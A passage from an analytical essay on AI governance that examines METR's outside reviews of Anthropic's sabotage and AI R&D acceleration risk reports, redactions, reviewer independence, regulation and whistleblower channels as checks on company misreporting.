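Outside reviewers can raise the chance of discovery. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what the redactions would hide from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

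METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report was much more critical. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and cited a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

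METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A company can therefore reach a correct conclusion with a poor argument, and a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell that the argument is poor. This problem would matter much more for a model close to the threshold.

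Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research applies when AI doubles the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

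The public wording was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most for the threshold. By October, METR's best estimate was about 2, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. With that range, a company could defend saying either that it had crossed the threshold or that it had not. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not worked on the assessment.

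Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR may not have caused the announcement, since Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The episode partly supports both sides of the dispute over the old policy. As Karnofsky would expect, Anthropic acknowledged crossing the threshold when doing so brought extra duties but no pause. But even without the threat of a pause, its public report had been more reassuring than its private one, so an outside reader was still needed.

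### How independent the reviewers are

METR's access has varied widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They could judge whether its argument followed from its evidence, but had no separate data to check whether Anthropic had left something out. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

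For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive internal data and staff interviews. METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Without that right, a company could hide the most damaging evidence and still advertise a favourable review. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

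A reviewer that needs AI companies' cooperation for future reviews has a reason to be lenient. METR relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies give it the model access and usage credits it needs for its research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies, relied on the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

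Karnofsky points out a further conflict of interest, since many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. He adds that a company might hesitate to invite reviewers at all, because it cannot easily defend itself against unfair criticism without revealing secrets.

The August report includes a cheaper kind of review, in which Claude checks Anthropic's assessment of misalignment in its own models. This may catch errors, but it can't replace an independent review, because Anthropic is assessing Claude models.

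A government body with legal powers could examine a developer's evidence without being invited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment and whatever else the company knows. Lawmakers could then see the redacted evidence and, if they kept it secret, Anthropic's competitors would not get it.

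### Outside limits, whistleblowers and published reasoning

If a regulator sets the limit, a developer can no longer redefine it when a model comes close. A limit that also binds competitors may reduce the gain from misreporting, because a developer that withholds a model loses fewer customers to rivals with equally dangerous ones. But a developer that measures its own risk still has a strong incentive to find a figure just below the limit, so a regulator's limit works best when someone outside the company does the testing.

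Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require safety practices that companies already follow. If he is right, safeguards that a company builds to meet its own limit can later become a legal minimum for everyone. A company that stops attempting an expensive safeguard also makes it harder for regulators to argue that the safeguard is practical.

Whistleblower channels raise the chance of discovery by using people who have already seen the evidence. If n employees know about a false report and each independently has a probability r of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does so is

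1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each of 20 employees independently has a 5% chance of exposing misreporting, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. In the payoff example, that would make misreporting a bad choice under the veto, where a loss of 40 deters it once the chance of discovery passes 25%. But employees who work closely together may all stay silent for the same reason, so the true chance could be much lower. SB 53 protects certain safety staff from retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

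These channels suit a precise veto better than net balancing. An employee can show that a test result was 12 when the company reported 4. Wrongdoing is much harder to show if the company reported the risk correctly but claimed a benefit that the employee considers inflated. A vague limit creates a similar problem, since an employee who thinks safeguards do not "sufficiently minimize" a risk may have only a difference of opinion to report.

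Having to publish its reasoning can influence a company even before outsiders read it. When Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards in 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they met the standard. Karnofsky says that when staff later considered changing the filters or granting exemptions, they often said they would have to explain the change in the next update. He thinks this discourages changes that increase risk but doesn't rule any of them out.

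Under net balancing, the most useful thing for a developer to publish would be a forecast that could be shown to be wrong. A developer might predict that its model will cut the time vaccine laboratories spend on design by 20% within a year, and name the laboratories that will measure the change. If the benefit didn't appear, a reviewer could discount the developer's next estimate. In the payoff example, exaggerating a benefit would stop being worthwhile for the developer only if such checks raised the chance of exposure from 5% to more than 25%.
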